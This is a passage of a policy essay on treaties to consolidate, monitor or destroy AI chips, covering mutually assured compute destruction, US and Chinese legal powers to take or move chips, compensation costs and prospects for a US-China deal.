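Moving the sites abroad would prevent Washington and Beijing from seizing their own chips just by sending in the police. Scher and colleagues also list this as an option outside their draft. It is central to Plan A, which puts American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, explains that the United States couldn't defend a data center in Mongolia against China but could destroy the chips as it left, so China would gain nothing by invading. If the sites were farther from the rival, the author expects a greater risk that the two countries would fight over them, that the owner would successfully defend them, or that nobody would bother to destroy them.

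Under mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), a government considering seizing its chips should expect to lose them and fall back on its reserves in cold storage. *Five counterintuitive insights* suggests that the reserves could also include specialized chips that can run only particular, safer models. These would preserve some of the economic benefits of AI after a collapse but would be of little use for a breakout.

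This arrangement needs host countries that will accept foreign data centers designed so they can be destroyed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although they are sovereign states that would bargain for security guarantees, technology and money. A host could also try to seize the chips, or threaten to close the sites during an unrelated dispute. The demolition equipment would have to work against seizure by the host as well as by the rival, and the host might reasonably ask who else could set it off.

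Davidson, writing for Forethought, also warns that a cheating country might copy its new models and research out of the data centers before they were destroyed, giving it a head start in the race to rebuild. It could also send troops to protect the sites, so he suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centers. He adds that a third AI power would complicate the plan. Some European data centers would have to be within reach of China and others within reach of the United States, and the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones it couldn't reach itself.

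Davidson's greatest doubt is still whether a government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation keeps countries from launching nuclear missiles, but under MACD it would keep them from punishing a cheat. He adds that the strikes would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By the later years of Plan A, that could mean destroying most of the physical economy. He suggests that highly reliable AI systems might eventually order the strikes without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but one false alarm could then wreck both economies.

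A critic of the AI Futures Project adds that radar can show that missiles are in the air, but nothing comparable shows that a dangerous AI project has begun. Governments would have to rely on experts who disagree with one another. This is a serious problem for detecting hidden cheating inside a monitored site, but much less serious for open seizure, because expelling the inspectors is a very clear signal. The critic also worries that a country less dependent on AI might start the exchange just to hurt its rival, which clear signals would not prevent.

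Plan A doesn't claim the arrangement would be very stable. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, and about a 20% chance that a secret project would overtake the deal. These are personal estimates, but they suggest that open collapse is the more likely failure.

### Monitored sites as targets

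The MIRI draft relies more on the threat of sabotage and attack. Scher and colleagues argue that consolidated chips are easier to watch and disable, and that a government expecting to lose its chips has less reason to attempt a breakout. An attacker could stop every chip at a site, possibly for months, by destroying its electrical substation, though the host could try to move the servers elsewhere.

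MIRI changed its wording on the chips of a state that persists in violating the treaty from "destroy" in its September 2025 notes to "disable" in November. The new word sounds less warlike and would cover cutting the power or triggering a killswitch, but it hardly narrows what states may do, because Article XII of the November draft still permits military action to "disable or destroy AI hardware". A temporary shutdown would be easier to reverse if the accusation proved false, but it would leave the host with chips it could repair.

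The draft doesn't require sites to be far from cities. It says attackers could probably shut down a data center without much collateral damage, and many data centers are already near cities. The precedents it cites include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The draft also says members won't treat a justified attack as an act of aggression, but a government that had just expelled the inspectors would be unlikely to feel bound by that clause.

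Knowing the facilities' coordinates would also help an enemy in a war unrelated to AI. A government that expects such a war might therefore refuse consolidation or insist on keeping reserves elsewhere.

### Whether scattered chips would be safer

A host government could still requisition chips that were left scattered and unmonitored, and other states would have less warning. If it secretly used 100 sites with 1,000 H100s each, every site could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and satellites would probably miss them all. With good links between the sites, the government could train a much larger model before anyone abroad knew it had started. It could also begin years earlier, since it wouldn't have to wait until it was willing to break a treaty openly.

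North Korea's other route to the bomb supports this reply. American officials accused it in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment, but outsiders didn't see an enrichment plant until November 2010, when North Korea showed one to visiting American scientists. By contrast, the world learned of the broken seals on the fuel rods within days.

A government that seized its monitored sites would immediately control nearly all of the country's chips. A hidden project would be much smaller, and Plan A's designers expect it to need more than a decade to become dangerous. Inspectors make secret cheating harder, but they can't physically stop an open seizure.

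How much consolidation adds to that danger depends on the alternative. Keeping monitored clusters is clearly riskier than dismantling the chip industry, after which a breakout might take a decade. But consolidation adds little risk compared with leaving the chips where they are, because the largest sites would exist anyway and the MIRI plan would mostly move clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips. A treaty could reduce that added risk further by sending those chips to separate sites with slow connections instead of adding them to places like Colossus 2.

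## Compensation for owners and the legal power to take or move chips

Companies own most AI chips and bought them lawfully, so a government that meant to comply with a chip treaty would need legal authority to take them, though one that broke the treaty could simply seize those on its territory. In the few sentences they give the problem, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use its constitutional power to take private property in return for payment, and they cite the law Congress passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

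### Taking a chip, moving it or restricting its use

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". An early commentator on the Constitution thought it was probably a response to armies seizing supplies during the Revolutionary War, so it has always concerned movable goods as well as land.

The Supreme Court confirmed this in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015). A program meant to steady the raisin market required growers to give the government part of their crop, 47% one year and 30% the next. In return, they got a share of any profit left after the government sold the raisins. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $480,000, the value of the raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the program was a taking.

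In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it took from growers, even though the growers kept a claim to leftover profits. The government therefore couldn't avoid compensating chip owners under a treaty by promising them a share of later revenue. The Court also held that the government couldn't require growers to surrender some raisins in order to sell the rest, because selling a crop is an ordinary use of property, unlike selling hazardous chemicals, which requires a permit that the government can attach conditions to. If Congress let companies run AI chips only if they gave up half of them, owners would compare their chips to the raisins, and the government would compare them to the chemicals. The government's argument would be stronger if courts accepted that advanced AI could kill everyone, but no court has considered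 that claim.

Restricting what owners do with their chips would be much cheaper than taking them. Courts weigh a rule's economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, and often find that no taking occurred. In Horne, the Supreme Court accepted that the government can ban the sale of raisins without automatically owing compensation. In Andrus v. Allard (1979), it upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that people already owned. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would probably need no compensation, since owners could still run existing models.

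Destruction is a harder case because the owner loses everything and the government gets nothing it can use. In Miller v. Schoene (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order landowners to cut down cedars that spread a disease to apple orchards, without paying for the trees. In United States v. Caltex (1952), it denied compensation to oil companies after the US Army destroyed their depots in Manila to keep them from the Japanese. A government destroying chips would cite both cases, but the disease and the Japanese army were immediate threats, while the danger from any particular data center is disputed.

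A more recent example involves bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster. In 2018 a federal rule classified them as machine guns and required owners to destroy them or hand them in without compensation. A federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation in 2021, partly because Congress had banned new machine guns long before. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2024 on other grounds. Chips were not banned when their owners bought them, so the owners' claim would be stronger, and a government planning to destroy chips should expect to pay for them.

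A court could treat an order to move chips as either a regulation or a taking. If the owner keeps title, can choose among licensed sites and can use the chips remotely, the order resembles a rule about where to store explosives. If officials take the servers away and leave them switched off in a warehouse, it looks more like the federal raisin program, which the Supreme Court ruled a taking in 2015. Courts usually base payment for a temporary taking on rental value. At an assumed $2 an hour, an H100 in constant use would earn about $17,500 a year before electricity and staff costs. After a year and a half, compensating the owner of a stored chip could cost the government more than buying it.

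Owners could also seek compensation for the inspections themselves. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken property by giving union organizers access to farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It said that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not count as takings, and that the government may require access as a condition of some permits. Stationing foreign inspectors permanently in a data center would probably be easier to defend against a takings claim if Congress first required a license to run large clusters and made access a condition of it.

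| Order | What the owner loses | Likely duty to pay in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stop large training runs | Some uses of the chips | Probably none |
| Move chips to a licensed site with remote access | Physical possession and choice of place | Unsettled |
| Seal chips in a government warehouse | All use for a time | Probably rental value |
| Destroy chips | Everything | Unsettled, but a claim would be strong |
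| Hand chips to the government | Everything | Market value |

### What a president could order alone

A president would need legal authority to take chips, even with the money to pay for them. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. That June, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer that he needed authority from Congress. Congress had passed laws allowing some seizures, but the administration admitted that it hadn't met their conditions and called one of the procedures too slow for the crisis.

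The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The remaining powers are narrower. As Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* explains, the president can require companies to prioritize national defense orders from the government, offer loans to increase production, and set up voluntary agreements with industry. The act also lets the president allocate materials and facilities. Under Commerce Department rules, an allocation order can forbid a company to use certain materials or require it to divert them to another purpose.

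A president might therefore be able to order a cloud company to stop training models, if the order counted as promoting national defense. The act protects companies from liability when they break a contract to obey such an order. The act would be a much weaker basis for removing servers, and it gives no power to destroy them.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which was resisting the Pentagon's terms for using its AI models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concluded that the legality depended on what the government demanded and that the act's ambiguities helped both sides. By the end of the week, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat. It moved instead to designate the company a supply-chain risk and ban it across the government,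 so the courts never had to decide how far the act reaches.

A treaty wouldn't by itself give the government the power to take or move chips. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president can't turn a treaty into binding domestic law when the treaty doesn't have that effect on its own, so Congress would have to pass a statute.

### The chemical weapons law as a model

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 shows what a law on taking or moving chips would need. It made it a crime for private citizens to violate the treaty's prohibitions, required companies to report on certain chemicals, and set out how to get a warrant if a company refused inspectors entry. It also let owners sue the United States for compensation if international inspectors took their property and for damages if an inspector leaked their trade secrets, two rights that cloud companies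 would surely want.

A chip law modeled on the chemical weapons law would need to change two provisions. One lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If a chip law copied it, China could reasonably complain that the president could close any data center to Chinese inspectors. The other bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad, which would rule out sending randomly chosen modules to a foreign laboratory before destruction.

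Federal prosecutors also relied on the law's broad wording to charge a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on the door and mailbox of her husband's lover. In Bond v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law didn't cover such a local crime. If Congress passed a similar law for chips, it would need to define a covered cluster carefully, or a prosecutor might one day use that law against an internet café.

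The time needed to pass laws and issue rules is a bigger problem. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its rules for industry at the end of 1999. The United States would probably miss the 120-day deadline in MIRI's draft treaty unless Congress passed an implementing law before the treaty took effect, because officials would still be waiting for legal permission to enter buildings.

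### China's law and the cryptocurrency mines

China's constitution also lets the state expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest, with compensation. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires fair and reasonable compensation and covers movable property, but its detailed expropriation rules concern land and buildings. For equipment, the clearest power is emergency requisition, after which the state must return the property and pay for any loss. A 2010 defense mobilization law has similar rules. Beijing would therefore also need a new law to destroy chips in line with its Civil Code.

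The Chinese government might not wait for explicit legal authority before taking or moving chips. In May 2021 a State Council committee announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining, which uses specialized computers in large buildings that draw a lot of power, much like data centers. Provinces carried it out within weeks. Sichuan ordered electricity companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days. In September national agencies banned new mines and told local governments to phase out the old ones. Miners received no general compensation, and many shipped their machines to the United States or Kazakhstan.

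The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from 44% in May to zero in July, then recovered to about 22% by September. The centre uses location data from groups of cooperating miners, and it suspected that some Chinese miners had never stopped and had hidden their locations. Beijing can evidently shut down an industry much faster than Washington could, since it controls the electricity companies and faces few lawsuits, but it's less clear that it can find everyone who keeps operating.

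AI chips would be easier to control than mining machines in some ways. State-owned telecommunications companies own some of the chips, and large firms such as Alibaba would find it hard to defy the government. But the miners had good reason to hide or export their machines, because they would have been paid nothing for handing them over. If Beijing also offered small chip owners nothing, American inspectors would have to worry about owners hiding chips as well as the state cheating.

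### Chips that belong to foreign firms

The Takings Clause also protects foreign owners. In Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States (1931), the Supreme Court held that a Russian company could claim compensation after the United States requisitioned its contracts for two ships. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze foreign property in a declared emergency. It allows outright confiscation only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, so that power would be of little use for a peacetime treaty.

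More commonly, American-owned chips will be in other countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the large American cloud companies often build data centers abroad, while most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China. The US government could order an American company to shut down its servers in Ireland, but Irish authorities would have to let inspectors in, and Irish and European law would govern any seizure. If the treaty didn't specify which government pays, each would have an incentive to say the other should.

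Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. If Malaysia removed the rented chips, the data center's owner could claim their value, while the Chinese customer could rely only on its contract.

Foreign owners can seek compensation before an international tribunal, as Vattenfall did over Germany's exit from nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany set early closing dates for its reactors. Vattenfall, a Swedish state company that owned shares in several of them, claimed about €4.7 billion. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the law wasn't an expropriation but that some companies still deserved compensation for wasted investment and lost production. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.4 billion. A government that only restricted the use of chips might likewise owe their owners compensation,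 even if a court found no expropriation.

### What a used chip is worth

Under the Horne ruling, compensation normally equals the property's market value when the government takes it. Companies' accounts use book value, which is the purchase price minus depreciation. Epoch AI estimates that H100s sold for about $30,700 in 2023 and that AI chips typically last three to six years. After three years, an H100 bought in 2023 would have a book value of about $15,000 on a six-year depreciation schedule, less than $8,000 on a four-year schedule, and zero on a three-year schedule. A treaty that compensated owners at book value would therefore pay more to companies that depreciate their chips more slowly.

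The price of new chips roughly caps the market value of old ones. The processor in NVIDIA's GB200 system costs $33,000 to $42,000 and is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At that price, computing capacity equal to one H100 costs about $15,000, so few buyers would pay much more for an old H100 unless new chips were unavailable. Other chips have very different prices for the same capacity.

| Chip | Price per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
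|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUv6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $15,000 |
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | $25,600 | 1 | $25,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 |
| NVIDIA H20 | $11,400 | 0.15 | $76,000 |

The prices come from Epoch AI's sales data and methodology and mostly date from 2024 and 2025. Google's chips look cheap because the figure is what Google pays its supplier, Broadcom, not what another buyer would pay for a TPU. If a treaty measured cuts in H100-equivalents and paid owners their purchase price, the cheapest way to comply would be to scrap Google's chips first. Google would object, and its planned sales of TPUs to Anthropic in 2026 would help a court find a fairer price.

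The H20 has a low speed rating, but it has a lot of memory and runs trained models well. A Chinese company paid for its H20s per H100-equivalent would therefore receive far less than it had spent on them.

A treaty would also change the chip prices used to set compensation. A ban on large training runs would lower them by reducing demand, while a limit on production would raise them by making existing chips scarcer. In United States v. Cors (1949), the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to pay a tugboat's owner for the part of the boat's value that came from the government's own wartime demand. An implementing law could avoid years of litigation by setting a valuation date that falls before the negotiations became public and publishing a price for each model and age of chip.

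### The bill for a 10% or 50% cut

Multiplying a country's stock of chips by a price gives a rough estimate of compensation. The table uses 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025 and 50 million a year later, with 72% in the United States and 8% in China. It values American capacity at $15,000 per H100-equivalent, based on the price of the GB200. Chinese buyers can't freely buy that chip, so the table values Chinese capacity at $26,000 per H100-equivalent, based on the approximate price of Huawei's 910C.

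| Country and date | Stock (H100-equivalents) | Cost of a 10% cut | Cost of a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, end of 2025 | 14.4 million | $22 billion | $108 billion |
| United States, end of 2026 | 36 million | $54 billion | $270 billion |
| China, end of 2025 | 1.6 million | $4 billion | $21 billion |
| China, end of 2026 | 4 million | $10 billion | $52 billion |

China's figure for 2025 includes smuggled chips. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* gives a lower count for Chinese companies, about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, which would reduce the cost by more than a quarter. It also cites a forecaster's estimate that the world invested $318 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025. Buying half of America's chips would have cost about a third of that, or roughly $800 per American household. Waiting a year would make the cost two and a half times as high.

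Epoch AI warns that chip prices leave out the substantial cost of servers, networks and buildings. By one estimate in its data, a complete eight-chip H100 server costs 38% more than its chips alone. If owners couldn't reuse the rest of the server, the American bill for a 50% cut at the end of 2025 would rise to about $150 billion.

A small cut could start with chips that nobody was using yet. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming that installation takes three months. A worldwide 10% cut would have required 2 million, or about half of those not yet running. No customer would have lost service immediately, but companies would have lost their newest hardware, some of which might have belonged to server makers such as Dell.

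Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China fund the treaty's inspectors, in proportions the two countries agree on. Their draft has no fund to compensate owners, so each government would presumably pay for the chips on its own territory. That would be manageable for the United States but harder for a poor country with one large foreign-owned data center. A chip treaty could include a fund like that of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Richer countries pay into that fund to cover poorer countries' costs of complying.

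The United States could also face the cost of compensation again if it withdrew. The draft's withdrawal rules would require it to give up its covered clusters, and American owners would still have a strong claim to payment. At the end of 2025, that payment would have been more than $200 billion.

### Empty buildings, power contracts and loans

Paying owners for their chips would not cover many of their other losses. Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts of computing equipment power per H100-equivalent. At that rate, removing half of the American stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 would have emptied about 6 gigawatts of data center space. That space would have cost about $60 billion to build, at a common industry figure of $10 million per megawatt. Owners would fill it again within months if chipmakers could keep selling, but it might stay empty for years under a production limit.

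Some owners would also have to keep paying for electricity they no longer needed. Under rules that Ohio regulators approved in 2025, the utility AEP Ohio charges large new data centers for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. Such rules protect other customers from paying for unused power lines. If a treaty cancelled the contracts, households would have to pay those costs again.

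American courts usually don't compensate a business for indirect losses when the government takes someone else's property. In Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's output during the First World War, so Omnia couldn't collect steel it had contracted to buy at a low price. The Supreme Court awarded Omnia nothing. AI companies that rent chips from cloud companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, might be in the same position. If the government took the chips, the cloud company would be paid for them, but the AI company might receive nothing for losing the hardware its business depends on.

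Lenders would be better protected, since the Supreme Court held in Armstrong v. United States (1960) that the government owed compensation to suppliers whose claims on unfinished boats it had wiped out. Epoch AI notes that chips and data centers often serve as collateral for loans, and that outside investors share ownership of some sites. The cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its NVIDIA chips in 2023 and $7.5 billion more in 2024.

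Suppose a company borrows $700 million to buy $1 billion of chips and repays the loan evenly over five years. After two years it still owes $420 million. If the government then takes the chips and pays their market value of $350 million, the lender receives the whole payment and is still owed $70 million, while the company has lost its income from the chips. Taking enough chips on these terms could bankrupt several smaller cloud companies at once and pass their losses to banks and pension funds. Paying above market value would prevent this, but it would also rescue investors who had lent too much against hardware that loses value quickly.

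### Buying chips from willing owners

Governments could avoid much of the litigation by offering terms that owners want to accept. Scher and colleagues list several inducements in their appendix. The government could buy chips outright, or let owners keep control of them in a monitored facility and subsidize their electricity there. It could also buy broken chips at a reduced price to keep anyone from repairing them for a hidden site. Scher and colleagues rate these programs very useful within a country for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful at 1,000, and give no rating at 10,000 or more. That seems right, since small owners are the hardest to find unless they come forward.

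Subsidized electricity would be a weak incentive for most owners. An H100 drawing 1.3 kilowatts all year uses about 11,400 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly $900 at 8 cents each. Even free electricity would be worth only about 5% of the rental income assumed earlier. A subsidy would matter more to owners of older, less efficient chips.

Buying the chips outright is simpler. At $15,000 each, 100,000 H100s from 500 small sites would cost $1.5 billion, and the government wouldn't have to find 130 megawatts of data center capacity for them. It would have to set the price for broken chips more carefully, because repair workshops compete for them. If three-quarters of dead H100s are repairable, each repair attempt costs $2,800 and a working chip sells for $15,000, a workshop could pay up to about $8,400 for a dead one. If the government offered a few hundred dollars, it would get only the chips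 that nobody could fix.

Australia ran a compulsory buyback after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996. The federal and state governments agreed within two weeks to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. Over the next year or so, owners handed in about 640,000 guns for destruction and received an average of about A$500 per gun. Australia's constitution requires the federal government to provide "just terms" when it acquires property. A one-year increase in the health insurance levy on income tax funded the buyback.

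Australia's gun buyback worked quickly because it combined a ban with a fair price. But several states had never registered rifles and shotguns, so nobody knew how many banned guns existed or what share the government had bought. Under a chip treaty, governments would have sales records, though these are least reliable for the small and secondhand owners whom a buyback is meant to reach. Buying half of America's chips at the end of 2025 would also have cost several hundred times as much as buying the Australian guns.

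A buyback on that scale would mostly be a negotiation with the five American companies that own most of the world's computing capacity. Germany's coal phase-out suggests a way to stop them from demanding too much. The German government invited owners of hard-coal power plants to bid for closure payments and accepted the lowest bids. In the first round, in 2020, the average winning bid was less than half the permitted maximum. A government buying chips could likewise invite bids per H100-equivalent and buy the capacity that owners valued least. With only five large sellers, though, it would need a credible threat of compulsory purchase to keep them from all bidding high.

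Krueger suggests paying small owners well above market value. That might bring in more hidden chips, but while factories were still selling new ones, it would also encourage people to buy chips to resell to the government. New Zealand's 2019 gun buyback, after the Christchurch mosque shootings, paid 95% of a listed base price for guns in near-new condition, 70% for used ones and 25% for those in poor condition. At those rates, nobody could profit by buying a new gun at the listed price and handing it in. A chip buyback could safely offer a premium only for chips that sales records showed were in the country before the talks began. Smuggled chips often lack such records, and their owners are among those the premium would most need to persuade.

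## Whether the United States, China and other states would agree

The U.S. and Chinese governments could each settle with chip owners at home, but they would have to agree with each other on how many chips each country gives up. The United States has far more to lose. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) estimate in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that it has roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, with a likely range of 9 to 12 times.

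### Equal cuts, equal ceilings and the American lead

Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing capacity and China has 10. The table shows what different rules would leave them.

| Rule | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Each destroys half | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 |
| Each destroys 5 units | 95 | 5 | 19 to 1 |
| Neither may have more than 10 units | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |
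| The United States destroys 85%, China 50% | 15 | 5 | 3 to 1 |

If both countries cut their chip stocks by the same percentage, the American lead would stay proportionally the same, however deep the cut. If the treaty then collapsed, the United States could still train a given model in a tenth of the time China would need. An equal ceiling set at China's level would erase that lead, but at the end of 2025 it would have required the United States to give up about 12.8 million H100-equivalents and China none.

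The larger side has accepted equal limits before, when the CFE Treaty required the Warsaw Pact to give up far more equipment than NATO. But the Soviet economy was failing, and Moscow had its own reasons to cut its army. American companies, by contrast, are buying chips as fast as they can get them.

Some American politicians already treat the present ratio as a minimum. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, would allow chip exports to China only while American capacity is at least ten times China's. A treaty that reduced the ratio to 3 to 1 would not meet his condition, even if it made both countries safer.

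The Trump administration has been more flexible, at least on chip sales. Rules it issued in January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, this could mean as many as 2 million chips, more than China's entire stock at the end of 2025. They would prefer a limit that kept the ratio around 8 or 9 to 1. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were building their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

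A limit on new chips could be a compromise between equal cuts and equal ceilings. If each country made its limit of 2 units a year and chips lasted five years, the original stocks would be gone after five years and both countries would have 10 units. The United States would lose its lead gradually, and American owners would get the full use of their existing chips. But China would have to wait, and the United States might leave the treaty before its lead disappeared.

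Negotiators would also have to agree on the starting ratio. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, four times the American government's figure. If all the chips were 910Cs, the difference between the two figures would be about 460,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of China's stock at the end of that year.

### Why both governments might want a deal

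MIRI's researchers expect even the winner of an AI race to die. Leaders who agreed would care less about having a lead and would mostly have economic losses left to bargain over. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has made a related argument that talk of a race with China is harmful because a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in an August 2026 Lawfare interview that Ngo might be right, but that the project had used the language of a race because policymakers in Washington already think that way.

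Plan A therefore doesn't depend on both governments fearing extinction. The AI Futures Project describes China as a country where power "would not concentrate by default". In its scenario, the United States is well ahead in AI and computing capacity by 2029, the extra capacity widens its lead, and falling behind becomes more frightening as AI improves. A deal would slow the United States, and the published research would help Chinese companies catch up.

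The United States would give up much of its lead in exchange for a lower risk of losing control of AI, and perhaps a lower risk of war. Kokotajlo ranks another world war third on his list of dangers, after loss of control and concentration of power. He thinks China and Russia might fear that an American superintelligence would undermine their governments, and might attack before it was finished.

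MIRI's staged version of its agreement would start with transparency and add other commitments gradually. In a post on countries that don't join, MIRI also suggests that the founding members pay for most of the early monitoring, so that smaller states can join cheaply. One advantage of starting with transparency is that two governments can exchange lists of data centers without changing who has more chips. It could also settle disputes like the one about Huawei's output. But the weaker side may prefer to leave its rival uncertain about what it has, and China has shown less of its computing infrastructure to outsiders than the United States has.

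### The critics' case

Friedman thinks Plan A's designers wrongly assume that a shared interest is enough for the United States and China to reach a deal. Both governments may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who gets the research and who inspects data centers linked to the military. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would be least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". Better monitoring wouldn't give either government a reason to agree, because it only shows whether a country is keeping a promise it has already made.

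The ratio table supports Friedman, since no row would obviously satisfy both sides. But a bargain might still be possible because governments can trade other things. Washington could accept a smaller lead in return for Chinese concessions on trade, or Beijing could accept a larger American stock in return for better access to chips. Friedman suggests conditional relief from export controls, along with crisis hotlines, advance notifications and limited access to declared civilian data centers. He mainly objects to attempting the whole bargain at once.

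Plan A suggests that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't yet appreciate how important superintelligence is and will change its position when it does. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI developed under foreign inspection. They see technological self-reliance as essential to the Party's security, and AI as a tool of government.

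He also doesn't think either state is well suited to its part. China is good at directing companies, land and electricity, but bad at independent auditing and at disclosing military activity truthfully. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but it can't quickly command its companies. Plan A needs both countries to have both sets of strengths within about three years. This objection applies equally to the MIRI draft, whose 120-day deadline allows less time.

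*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay criticizing the AI Futures Project's scenario, questions whether China would think it needed a deal. Its author puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and doesn't know whether it will grow. China leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. A confident, rising China might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a decline it doesn't expect.

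One of the scenario's authors conceded that the argument for Chinese interest in a deal would be significantly weaker if China were catching up. But he added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind generally wants one more. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes a deal hard to time, because each government's interest rises as the other's falls. A deal is probably most likely when neither is sure who will win.

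The essay also argues that there is no procedure for settling disputes because any that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. The MIRI draft deals with this by requiring the two governments to agree. A deadlock under that draft would mostly leave the existing limits in force. Under Plan A, a deadlock over a new training method could leave one country using it while the other objected, which is more dangerous.

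MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make a more modest proposal in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution in July. They want technical experts from the two countries to meet regularly and share methods for testing AI models and reducing a few specific risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. Neither side would give anything up in exchange for a concession. They cite the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Each government already supported this principle, so neither had to rely on the other's promise.

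MacCarthy and Schonander are cautious partly because talks on AI between the United States and China in Geneva in May 2024 drifted into trade. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent mostly political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep two topics off the agenda: export controls and China's support for open models, which anyone can download. Beijing would see pressure on either as an attempt to hold back its AI industry.

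A consolidation treaty would have to address export controls, because it would determine which countries may buy and make chips. Their proposal could still serve as the first stage of MIRI's path, since they accept that limits on AI might follow once the two sides had built some trust. The disagreement is about whether there is time for that. If building trust took five years, there would be many times more chips to find, and better algorithms would have made small clusters more dangerous. But a failed treaty negotiation could also end the technical meetings.

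### What Washington and Beijing have done so far

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments confirmed they would begin talks on AI. In September they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

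In November Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander recommended.

At home, the Trump administration has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported, but it isn't legally enforceable. It would not give a president authority to count, move or destroy anyone's chips.

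Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump told the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle AI.

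The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by the end of the month neither government had explained how it would work.

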